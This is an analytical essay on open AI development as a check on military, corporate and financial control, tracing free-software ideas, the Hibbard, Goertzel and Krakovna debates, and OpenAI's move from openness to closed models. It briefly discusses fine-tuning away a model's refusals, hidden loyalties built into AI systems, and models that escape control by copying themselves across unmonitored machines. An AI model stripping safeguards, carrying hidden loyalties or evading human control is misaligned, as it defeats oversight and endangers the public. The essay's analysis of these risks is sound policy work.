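# Open development of AI as a safeguard against military and corporate control

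## What open AI is and how it is supposed to limit control

Open development of artificial intelligence means publishing enough of an AI system that people outside the organisation that built it can run, study and change it. Some researchers and free-software advocates have defended the practice as a political safeguard since at least 2008, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed open-source AI in a paper. They worry that an army, a company or a group of investors could gain sole control of a very powerful technology. Open development is meant to prevent this by making the same system available to everyone.

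Critics reply that "everyone" includes criminals and hostile states, that nobody can recall a published system, and that publication would make it harder to stop an AI that had escaped human control. Both sides use "open" to mean several different things, and much of the dispute depends on which meaning they intend.

### Models, weights and fine-tuning

Most of the systems at issue are language models. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out arbitrary. During training, the model tries to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and after each attempt an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Nobody writes the weights by hand, but together they determine what the model does. Training a leading model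 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than a hundred experts. Anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids that cost. They can also train the model further on their own material, which is called fine-tuning. This takes far less computing power than the original training, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can use it to undo that training.

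### From free software to open weights

The idea of openness comes from ordinary software. In 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman, who had been unable to fix a jamming office printer because its code was secret, announced the GNU Project, a plan for an operating system that its users would control. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program's users must have, numbered from zero:

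- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of their modified versions.

"Free" here refers to liberty, and a free program may cost money. The freedoms must also be permanent, so a program is not free if its developer can revoke the licence of a user who has done nothing wrong. Where users lack these freedoms, the developer controls the program and, through it, the users. The project calls such a program "an instrument of unjust power".

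Freedoms 1 and 3 require the source code, meaning the form of a program that its developers prefer to work on. It is not obvious what that form is for a model. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, decided that an open-source AI system must come with its weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer may hold back data that it cannot share if it describes them. Most models that people call "open source" do not meet this definition and are only open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights and little else.

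Some advocates think even this definition is too lax. Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, objected that the training data *is* the source code of a neural network, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. In a talk at FOSDEM, a yearly conference of free-software developers, the Free Software Foundation likewise argued that the data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* counters that researchers who want to modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data. Both sides are partly right, because fine-tuning needs only the weights, but rebuilding a model or finding out what went into it requires the data.

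| What outsiders can do | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Its outputs, through the developer's service | The weights too, but not the full training code or data | Weights, code and a full account of the data |
| Change | Only through whatever fine-tuning the developer offers | Fine-tune it freely, given the hardware | Fine-tune it, or alter the recipe and train again |
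| Run | On the developer's terms | On their own or rented computers, subject to the licence | On any computer, for any purpose |
| Keep | Until the developer withdraws it | Indefinitely, though the licence may impose conditions | Indefinitely, along with the knowledge to build a successor |

The table's three columns simplify the seven levels of access that Bengio and colleagues distinguish. The bottom row matters most for control. People who download an open-weight model can keep it permanently, but they still depend on the developer for newer models.

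### What an owner could do alone

A military that owns AI could replace soldiers with machines. Traditional coups need many human conspirators, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes, and any of them might refuse to take part or reveal the plot. Weapons that obey one person remove that obstacle. The force need not be large. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-enabled coups* that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other troops from intervening. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that a government could use AI to watch an entire population without enlisting millions of citizens.

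A company that kept its best system for internal use might acquire intelligence analysis tools and cyberweapons of a kind that only states have had. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that it might do so without the democratic checks that states are supposed to have. Its chief executive could also build hidden loyalties into systems that the company sells to others, including the army.

Financial owners get less attention in the literature. An investor does not operate the model, but may decide what the company builds and who can buy it, and collects the proceeds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) comes closest to spelling out the danger. It concerns countries and companies, but its argument applies equally to a large fund. Suppose two groups are on the same growth curve, one of them a year ahead. If wealth doubles every year, the leader is always twice as rich. If each doubling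 comes sooner than the last, the same one-year lead makes the leader four times as rich, then eight times. The leader could use the extra wealth to take control of rare earth minerals or sites for power stations before anyone else recognised their importance.

### The argument for openness

Self (2025), in *Your digital life isn't yours*, makes the free-software case against corporate owners. Machine-learning systems already filter job applications and may decide who gets a loan, yet their code and data are secret, and so power gathers in a few companies. Self compares the public to American farmers who own John Deere tractors and cannot repair them, because the software inside obeys the manufacturer. With military and financial owners added, the argument has seven steps:

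1. Advanced AI will give great power to whoever controls it.
2. If only the owner can inspect, change and run an AI system, the owner alone controls it.
3. No army, company or investor deserves trust with power that nobody else can check.
4. Open release gives outsiders a real check on the owner.
5. Open release does less harm than it prevents.
6. No other arrangement would check owners as well at a lower cost.
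7. Therefore developers should build AI openly.

Many of the people most worried about open release accept the first three premises, though these are open to some dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. It also holds that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe.

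Premise 6 is more vulnerable than it looks, and Self does not discuss it. Davidson and colleagues, who are very worried about sole control, recommend that AI projects share their most capable systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Neither measure requires releasing the weights publicly. An advocate of openness has to explain why a small group of holders would not be enough, perhaps because its members could collude or because a government could pressure all of them at once.

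On premise 4, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that openness alone does not redistribute control. A large firm can publish a model, benefit from outside contributors' unpaid work, see its own tools become the industry standard and still keep the data centres. Whether releasing a model limits its owner's control depends on the mechanism, and advocates have three in mind.

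### Transparency, exit and wide possession

The mildest check is transparency, which lets outsiders see what the system does and object. Releasing the weights alone provides some of this transparency. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, points out that auditors can compare a downloaded model with its developer's claims, and that some research into a model's inner workings is impossible without direct access to the weights. To learn *why* a model behaves as it does, researchers also need the data and code. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed the model memorising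 and forgetting it, an experiment that only a full release allowed. Such access might also expose a hidden loyalty. Full transparency therefore requires open-source AI. Even then, publishing a model shows outsiders what it can do, but not what an army is doing with its copy.

Open AI can also limit control by letting users leave a supplier. Users who can leave need not accept whatever the supplier decides, and a supplier that knows this may behave better towards those who stay. Open weights are enough to make leaving possible if the licence lasts and the user has suitable hardware or can hire a host other than the developer. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a judgement by Kapoor and colleagues that open-weight models are probably essential protection against a reversal in a company's strategy. A customer can also move from one closed supplier to another, but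 only with the new supplier's consent. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a marketplace where usage shifts between open and closed models as their relative prices and capabilities change, which is some evidence that open models put commercial pressure on closed ones.

The most ambitious hope is wide possession, in which so many parties hold the capability that no owner can dominate the rest. This too needs only open weights, but the model has to be close to the frontier. An older model may be good enough for a user who wants to leave a supplier, but it can't counter a much stronger one. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, at under a year. Holders also need computers to run the models, which leaves many of them dependent on companies that rent out computing power. Tse and colleagues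 find it reassuring that only well-resourced actors can serve and fine-tune the largest open-weight models, because this limits misuse. It also limits how widely those models can spread power.

### Misuse, loss of control and irreversible release

The misuse objection is that people can easily remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and run it where no one is watching. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for how much this adds to what the person could already do, and OpenAI tried to measure it for its gpt-oss models before releasing them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can increase risk substantially even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

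A more speculative objection is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be small enough to run on a cluster of computers that no authority monitors. If it could also copy itself to new machines, the remaining countermeasures would be about as drastic as shutting down the global internet. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. Z.AI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it may fairly describe the evidence so far. That evidence offers limited reassurance, because *The Closing Window* is about a kind of model that nobody has yet released.

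Both objections would be much weaker if a developer could undo a release. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, cut off an abuser, repair a safeguard or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the company can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Websites can delete their copies, which deters casual users but not determined ones. If someone later discovers how to strip a model's safeguards, the method will work on every copy already in circulation, and stopping a runaway model would require finding all of them. This is an argument for waiting, since a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later.

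Users can stop depending on a developer because it cannot take back the weights it has released. If it could recall them from a criminal, it could also recall them from a newspaper, a foreign ministry or a customer who had fallen out with it. This is why the GNU Project insists on permanence.

### Denying exclusive control and denying use

Open release can keep an army from being the only holder of a model, but at the expense of keeping the army from using it. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman rejects licences with a "no military use" clause, partly because he is not a pacifist and has supported efforts to get armies to adopt free software, which they can check for back doors. He also thinks such clauses would fail, because licences are enforceable only through the state, and a state that wants to torture people will ignore a software licence. The Free Software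 Foundation took the same position on AI in April 2026, when it rejected licences that ban a list of harmful applications, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* (2026). On this view, developers who use licences to keep their models out of surveillance are exercising the kind of power over users that free software exists to abolish.

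A closed developer, by contrast, can turn an army away, at least until a government finds a way to compel it, but only because it has the sole control that worried Hibbard and Stallman's followers. Someone mainly concerned about autonomous weapons might reasonably prefer a company that controls access and would refuse military use on moral grounds, while someone mainly concerned about a coup might prefer that no one control access.

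Open release may not fully achieve even the first aim. CSET suggests that armed forces may find open models too unreliable for sensitive work and commission closed ones instead, in which case the public weights would not act as a check on them. An army can also make a private version of a public model. The GNU Project's rules allow anyone to modify a program and use it without telling anyone. Copyleft, the licence term that requires people to pass on the same freedoms with every copy they distribute, does not apply to a version the army keeps to itself. Everyone else would still have the original model, but not the version the army had fine-tuned on classified data.

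## The first proposals for open-source AI, 2008 to 2016

In March 2008 researchers met in Memphis for AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the range of problems a person can. Nobody there had built such a system, but in the workshop programme Bill Hibbard argued for making one open source, and *OpenCog* (Hart and Goertzel, 2008) introduced a software project of the same name for doing so.

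### Hibbard's case for openness

In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard predicted that machines would become far more intelligent than people during this century, and that under present laws and markets this would lead to disaster. The machines would do every job more efficiently than humans, so their owners would grow rich while nearly everyone else lost any way to earn a living. People would also buy artificial extensions to their brains, so intelligence would depend on money, and the poor would be unable to follow the language that the most intelligent humans and machines used to discuss politics. Most writers on the subject pictured AI turning against humanity, but Hibbard wanted them to worry as well about a small group of humans using AI to rule everyone else.

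Hibbard based his remedy on how people already deal with experts who act on their behalf, as legislators do for voters and company executives do for shareholders. Some of these agents are corrupt, serving themselves at the expense of the people they represent, and an essential protection is to let those people see what their agents are doing. Hibbard argued that anyone who designs a superhuman AI, or controls the money and machines for it, is an agent of all humanity, because the results will affect everyone so deeply. The law does not recognise this and the designers may not feel it, so he wanted law and public opinion to change so that humanity could demand transparency from its agents, including an open-source design.

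Hibbard's step from affecting people to representing them is weak, because a factory that pollutes a river affects the towns downstream without becoming their agent. But he hardly needs this step, since power over other people is already a good reason for scrutiny. A more serious gap is that shareholders see audited accounts, not everything in the company's files, and the 2008 paper doesn't explain why inspectors sworn to secrecy wouldn't be enough for AI. Hibbard gave an answer in *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), where he rejected confidential auditors because industries so often capture their regulators, and because control of humanity is too much to entrust to any small group.

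Hibbard also argued that openness would help people find mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to humans however much it improved itself. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard thought this reply failed because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so anyone who cannot prove a limit on what it does there cannot prove a limit on its intentions either. He thought the next best thing to a proof was having as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. If someone did produce a proof, outsiders could still find errors in it and check that the actual software met its conditions.

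Hibbard's remaining argument was political. Only governments can change the law, and he expected the public to cooperate more if they, and experts they trusted, could see what the developers were doing. The Singularity Institute puzzled him because Yudkowsky held that only strict constraints on AI design would avert disaster, yet had expressed contempt for politics. Hibbard could not see who would enforce the constraints if governments did not.

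### Misuse and the comparison with weapons

Hibbard answered the misuse objection by arguing that benign and competent people must outcompete malicious and incompetent ones, and that their AIs must then stop the harmful AIs. He expected this to work for two main reasons. One was that AI would probably appear first in a liberal democracy, and that democratic governments control far more technological resources than any other institution, so they would outcompete others if the design were open. The other was that progress would be gradual. People would get used to talking computers and household robots, and start to argue about what was coming, long before machines reached human level. Even after that, years or decades might pass before any explosive growth in intelligence, because a new mind has to learn by interacting with the world.

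Hibbard addressed the obvious objection that nobody publishes the design of a nuclear bomb. He conceded that secrecy had arguably helped with nuclear and biological weapons, but he thought they were poor analogies for AI because they only kill and harm. An elite that used them would destroy some of the productive capacity it lives on and lose its legitimacy, so it has reasons to hold back, whereas using AI selfishly would make it more powerful without any loss of productive capacity. AI can also stop other people from developing AI, which is much less true of nuclear and biological weapons.

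This explains why a secret AI would be more dangerous in its owners' hands than a secret bomb, but it does little to answer the worry about outsiders. Secrecy about biological weapons protects the public mainly from people who do not care about productive capacity or legitimacy. If an open AI could help such people make a weapon, the analogy would hold. The point about stopping others is also a problem for Hibbard. If AI can suppress rival AIs, the benign AIs he relies on would have the power he fears, and the outcome would depend on who directed them.

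Hibbard would presumably say that an elected government should direct them, under public scrutiny. Everyone would have the design, but the government with the most computers would have the strongest AI. His proposal therefore relies on transparency rather than on many people having powerful AI, and it works only if both of his expectations come true. If progress were sudden, voters would have no time to react, and if companies or dictators had the most computers, they would benefit most from an open design.

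Hibbard's modest evidence came from his experience with Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions that he had released as open source in 1989. None of his fears came true, strangers were generous with their help, and the mailing lists never had a flame war. Meanwhile, mistrust plagued a proprietary system in his own department. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it is also limited because few people have a motive to misuse a program like Vis5D.

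### OpenCog

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher behind OpenCog, had held similar views for longer. In a talk reproduced in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), he recalled thinking in the 1990s that a large-scale AGI would need decentralised control to keep it away from "centralized entities with narrow goals". In 1995, when he was still too young to stand for US president, he announced that he would run in future on a "decentralizationist" platform. His company, Novamente, built an AI system and in 2008 published large parts of the code as OpenCog, under a copyleft licence.

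Unlike a language model, OpenCog is built around the Atomspace, a database that stores knowledge as a network of nodes and links. A link can join several nodes or point to another link, so the network can hold statements about statements. Separate programs for logical reasoning, spotting patterns, evolving new programs and directing attention all read from this network and write to it. The developers hoped that when one kind of reasoning got stuck, another would take over. Programmers wrote much of this code by hand and other programmers could read it, so Hibbard's idea of many people searching a design for errors suits the system quite well.

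The Singularity Institute provided some of OpenCog's seed funding, jointly with Novamente, and made Goertzel its director of research, but its interest faded after a change of leadership. Goertzel described the disagreement in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. The "scary idea" was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. Some of his readers believed this and told him they hoped OpenCog would fail. Goertzel found no clear argument for the idea and was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for mass destruction. That worry is in tension with open-source development, since publishing the code makes such misuse easier.

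### Goertzel and Pitt on elites and terrorists

Goertzel took up the problem two years later with Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) said they believed intuitively that open development is safer, and they gave their reasons but did not try to prove it. They distrusted self-appointed elites that claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They had more confidence in the collective intelligence of large numbers of people and cited Linus's law, a programmers' maxim that enough people looking at a program will find all its bugs.

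They also doubted that secrecy works. Someone could subvert the leaders of a closed project, outsiders could seize it by force, or a member could defect and take the technology with them. This is probably their best argument, because it applies even if the elite is trustworthy. But it does not show that secrecy is useless, since a theft gives the system to one more party rather than to everyone, as publication would.

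Goertzel and Pitt also acknowledged that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something terribly destructive. They thought it impossible to weigh this danger rigorously against the benefits, since any calculation would need too many assumptions and nobody understood even how existing public technical knowledge affected safety. Plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public, yet the many existing terrorist groups made little use of it. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that people who join such groups are seldom able to turn published research into working technology, but they could not estimate how much protection this gives.

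Their explanation is plausible for textbooks and research papers but less comforting for AI, because a capable model can provide some of the skill that the terrorists lack. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that by mid-October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, working without human direction, had found 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the core of the widely used open-source operating system. Flaws of this kind let someone with limited access to a computer take it over. The model also wrote patches, which a human researcher reviewed. OpenAI was repairing Linux, but attackers could use a comparable model to find the same flaws, and would need fewer experts than in 2012.

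Goertzel and Pitt did not expect governments to solve the problem. Once a breakthrough had made the value of AGI obvious, any country that banned it would fall behind the others. A treaty would be hard to enforce because AI research, unlike a nuclear test, cannot be detected from abroad. They did discuss an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would watch and police the whole world until humanity was ready for something more advanced, but conceded that they did not know how it could come to power ethically. The idea is surprising from writers so suspicious of elites, since whoever chose the Nanny's goals would have more power than any elite before them.

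### What became of OpenCog

OpenCog never became powerful enough to test any of this. *OpenCog Hyperon* describes OpenCog as a system that was hard to use and did not scale. Two developers connected it to Torch, a library for building neural networks, but OpenCog ran much more slowly than the neural software, especially on the graphics chips that such networks use. Around 2020 several of its developers considered rebuilding it almost from scratch, which led to a successor called Hyperon.

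According to a notice on OpenCog's main code repository, the repository has been obsolete since 2021 and its code is "very far" from AGI. Some parts continue separately, including the Atomspace, which the organisation lists on its page as active and supported. It also says there that the commercial projects built on OpenCog "don't pay the bills".

An early test version of Hyperon came out in November 2025. IT Brief Australia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025) reports that Goertzel's organisation, SingularityNET, released it alongside a blockchain network that no single company would control.

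The project illustrates one benefit of openness. The Singularity Institute stopped funding OpenCog and later favoured closed development, but it could not withdraw the code, and other people went on using it for years. But armies and companies probably had little reason to want OpenCog for themselves.

### The 2016 petition and Krakovna's objection

By 2016 Hibbard and Goertzel wanted a public movement. They conceived a petition with Nick Baladis, a student at MIT. Staff at iCog Labs, an AI firm in Addis Ababa, put it online. *Transparent AI*, by Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues, invited signatures from anyone who agreed that advanced AI "should be developed and deployed in a transparent and open way".

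*Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, called for openness about how AI works and what its owners use it for. It argued that openness about how AI works would let computer scientists everywhere look for vulnerabilities, as they do with Linux, and let people in poor countries adapt the technology without waiting for a corporation to find it profitable. Openness about its uses would expose AI that companies had built to persuade people to buy products or support candidates. It would also inform the public about military AI, creating pressure for treaties like those that ban biological and chemical weapons. The article acknowledged that closed development had far more money, computers and staff.

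On 15 March 2016 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna objected that the petition combined two proposals that should be separate. She was replying to a message from Hibbard (2016) in *Getting the word out about the petition*, a thread in the campaign's online group. Krakovna agreed that the public should know what AI is used for and how it works. But she thought it dangerous to publish the code of an advanced AI, because the code might contain bugs that would do harm in laypeople's hands, or lack safeguards against people with bad intentions.

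That August, Krakovna (2016) developed this into a compromise. *Clopen AI* distinguished strategic information, such as a developer's goals and forecasts, from technical information, such as papers, data and code. She favoured sharing papers and data, since rebuilding a working system from them is hard. She would not release all the code of an AGI, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might copy itself across the internet. Of the code, developers could publish only the objective function, the part that defines the system's goal, so that outsiders could judge the goal without being able to build the system.

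Krakovna's general distinction is sound, and it exposes a gap in the petition. A military could disclose what it uses AI for without publishing any code. Her specific compromise is less useful now, because a language model's initial objective is to predict the next word, and the public would learn almost nothing from that about how the finished model will behave. Her list of technical information also left out the weights, which are now the most valuable thing a developer can release or withhold.

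Hibbard replied the next day in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but mostly addressed *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander criticised open development. Goertzel followed on 20 March with *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on the blog The Multiverse According to Ben. He said that neither he nor the opponents of openness had a decisive argument, and that the answer depended on what AGI turned out to be like. If it needed only one fairly simple trick, a trustworthy group that found the trick might reasonably keep it secret. If it needed many different components, he thought a secret would probably leak during the years of work, and a large and varied community would build a better system than a closed team with commercial goals.

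### How the assumptions have held up

Neither of Goertzel's alternatives quite describes what happened. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and the basic method is public, but most people lack the data and computing power to train a leading model. This weakens an argument that the early advocates relied on heavily. Hibbard (2017) argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that giving algorithms to "bad guys" was no great help to them, because they would still have to gather data about the world. Governments could detect that, along with their heavy use of processors and electricity. This is a fair defence of publishing algorithms, but it fails for weights, which already contain what the model learned from its data. Someone who downloads them can skip the data gathering and heavy computing that Hibbard expected governments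 to detect.

His expectation about resources was half right. The leading models appeared first in a democracy, but companies built them. By 2023 Hibbard wrote that the most advanced research was done at advertising companies such as Google and Facebook. Elected governments can still regulate those firms, but his answer to misuse required governments to own the strongest AI, and they do not. The imbalance acknowledged in the 2016 petition also remains. Turner (2026), in *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*, reported on a non-profit's $42 million program of grants and investments for people developing AGI in the open. According to the AI Forecast Ledger, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion less than five months later, more than 250 times as much.

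The assumption of gradual progress has held up best so far. People did get to know weaker AIs by talking to them, and a political debate followed, much as Hibbard predicted. His belief in a further delay of years or decades after human-level AI looks more doubtful. He based it on the time a mind needs to learn from experience, but language models learn in bulk from text that people have already written, and anyone who has a trained model can copy it as a file. Progress is also speeding up. The AI Forecast Ledger cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, likely because the company uses AI extensively in its own research.

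Having many people search for errors has a mixed record. Linux was the petition's main example of the benefits of open development, yet after decades of public scrutiny it still contained the 948 flaws that OpenAI's model found. But anyone can search Linux this way because its code is public. Published weights are also open to inspection, but they are harder to check because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code.

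Goertzel also answered people who thought that large companies would buy any open project that made progress. He wrote that some developers, including OpenCog's, were too idealistic to sell, and that others were already rich, "like the folks behind OpenAI". But in a list of readings on open AI he compiled the same year, he noted that OpenAI had not committed to staying open in the long term.

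## OpenAI: founded to share AI, then closed

OpenAI's founders discussed limits to its openness before it had a name. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he suggested a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation. Five people, including himself and Musk, would decide how to use it "for the good of the world" when the answer was not obvious, and they would keep discussing which work to release. These messages are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and became public through a later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

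### The plan of December 2015

The public announcement mentioned none of these discussions. On 11 December OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company that could put humanity first because it had no shareholders to make money for. It wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. The version now on OpenAI's site ends that sentence with "as possible", but Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which the Future of Life Institute posted on 11 December, has "as is possible safely". OpenAI's researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish, and it would share any patents with the world. Funders had committed $1 billion.

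Altman told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that Scott Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex, that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually. He said it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of "just Google". Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI vastly stronger than everything else would be much worse, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

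OpenAI was founded in the hope that sharing AI widely would be a safeguard. This depended on OpenAI keeping up with the strongest laboratories, but on the day of the launch Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

### Sharing less

Three weeks later an acquaintance sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay criticising the plan, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, answered in less than an hour. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI and progress was sudden, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. It would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied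 "Yup".

Sutskever wanted OpenAI to close eventually for safety reasons, but to stay open in the meantime to help it recruit. OpenAI was competing for researchers with firms that paid far more, and it could offer the freedom to publish in place of higher pay. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, reported in February 2016 that new recruits were getting $175,000 a year plus a $125,000 bonus, while one candidate was earning $800,000 at Facebook.

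The founders disclosed some of their reservations. In March 2016 a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. With Musk's approval, Brockman replied that this was the best approach in the short term, but that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology. It would still give away "all the benefits" of its research, though a reader of Altman's interview would have expected it to give away the technology itself.

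In an account published during its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing. The non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Musk and the other leaders wanted a for-profit company, but Musk asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The others refused because they thought giving any one person absolute control would go against the mission, and Musk left in February 2018.

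Shortly before he left, Musk relayed a colleague's argument against publishing. In sdan's copy of the e-mails (2024), the colleague warned that if OpenAI kept doing open research but could not seriously compete with Google, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale. The argument is commercial, but it is also a good objection to OpenAI's founding plan and to Hibbard's.

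OpenAI still gave safety as its official reason for sharing less. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that it released most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and found that a promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities" disappeared the same year.

### GPT-2 and the closed models

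The charter's prediction came true in February 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on the text of 8 million web pages, and the model could write a coherent page on many subjects. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam or abuse. OpenAI's researchers were not sure this was right. They knew other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion about publishing.

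In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing increasingly large versions and watching for harm before each step. The first was 8% of the size of the full model and the second about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI also gave the bigger versions to selected research partners. It found no significant misuse and released the full weights that November. Altman now calls the original worry "misplaced". This was a fair test of staged release, since OpenAI stated its fears, looked for evidence and changed its mind. But we can learn little from it about later models, because GPT-2 could not do much damage.

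A year later, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model through an online service. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, the models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights, and OpenAI could cut off customers who did harm.

By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI would not even disclose the model's size or training data. Sutskever said the secrecy was mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment", as Kahn (2023) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could more easily do serious harm. He also said "We were wrong" about the original policy of openness, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy*.

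OpenAI gave safety as its reason for withholding GPT-2, cited both safety and revenue for GPT-3, and named competition first for GPT-4. The safety reasons may still have been sincere. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers using its models. If those hackers had been running downloaded weights on their own machines, OpenAI would not have seen them. But from 2020 on, commercial pressure and caution both favoured secrecy, so the company's conduct can't show which it would have put first if they had conflicted.

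Competition later pushed OpenAI back toward openness. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology, as Fortune (2025) reported. That August, OpenAI released the gpt-oss open-weight models.

OpenAI still describes its aim as spreading power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants the second outcome. He meant that everyone should have access to AI, mostly through OpenAI's products. This is a benefit, and hundreds of millions of people use the free version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI can withdraw that access. The parts of its founding plan that nobody can now reverse are the models it released openly, such as GPT-2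 and the speech-recognition model Whisper.

### What the Musk lawsuit settled

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying a charity to which he had given $38 million. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the advisory verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported from the verdict form that the jury had answered only questions about the time limit. Musk announced the next day that he would appeal, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality".

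The court therefore did not decide whether the founders had made a binding promise or broken one. The dispute was also more about profit than openness. OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever and that Musk knew this. Its best evidence on openness is Musk's private "Yup", which shows that he accepted that OpenAI would share less science, but not that donors, recruits or the public had been told.

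Altman testified that the founders had not thought AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". By then OpenAI was worth $852 billion. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company's board included investors who directly receive a share of its profits.

### Alexander's case against opening AI

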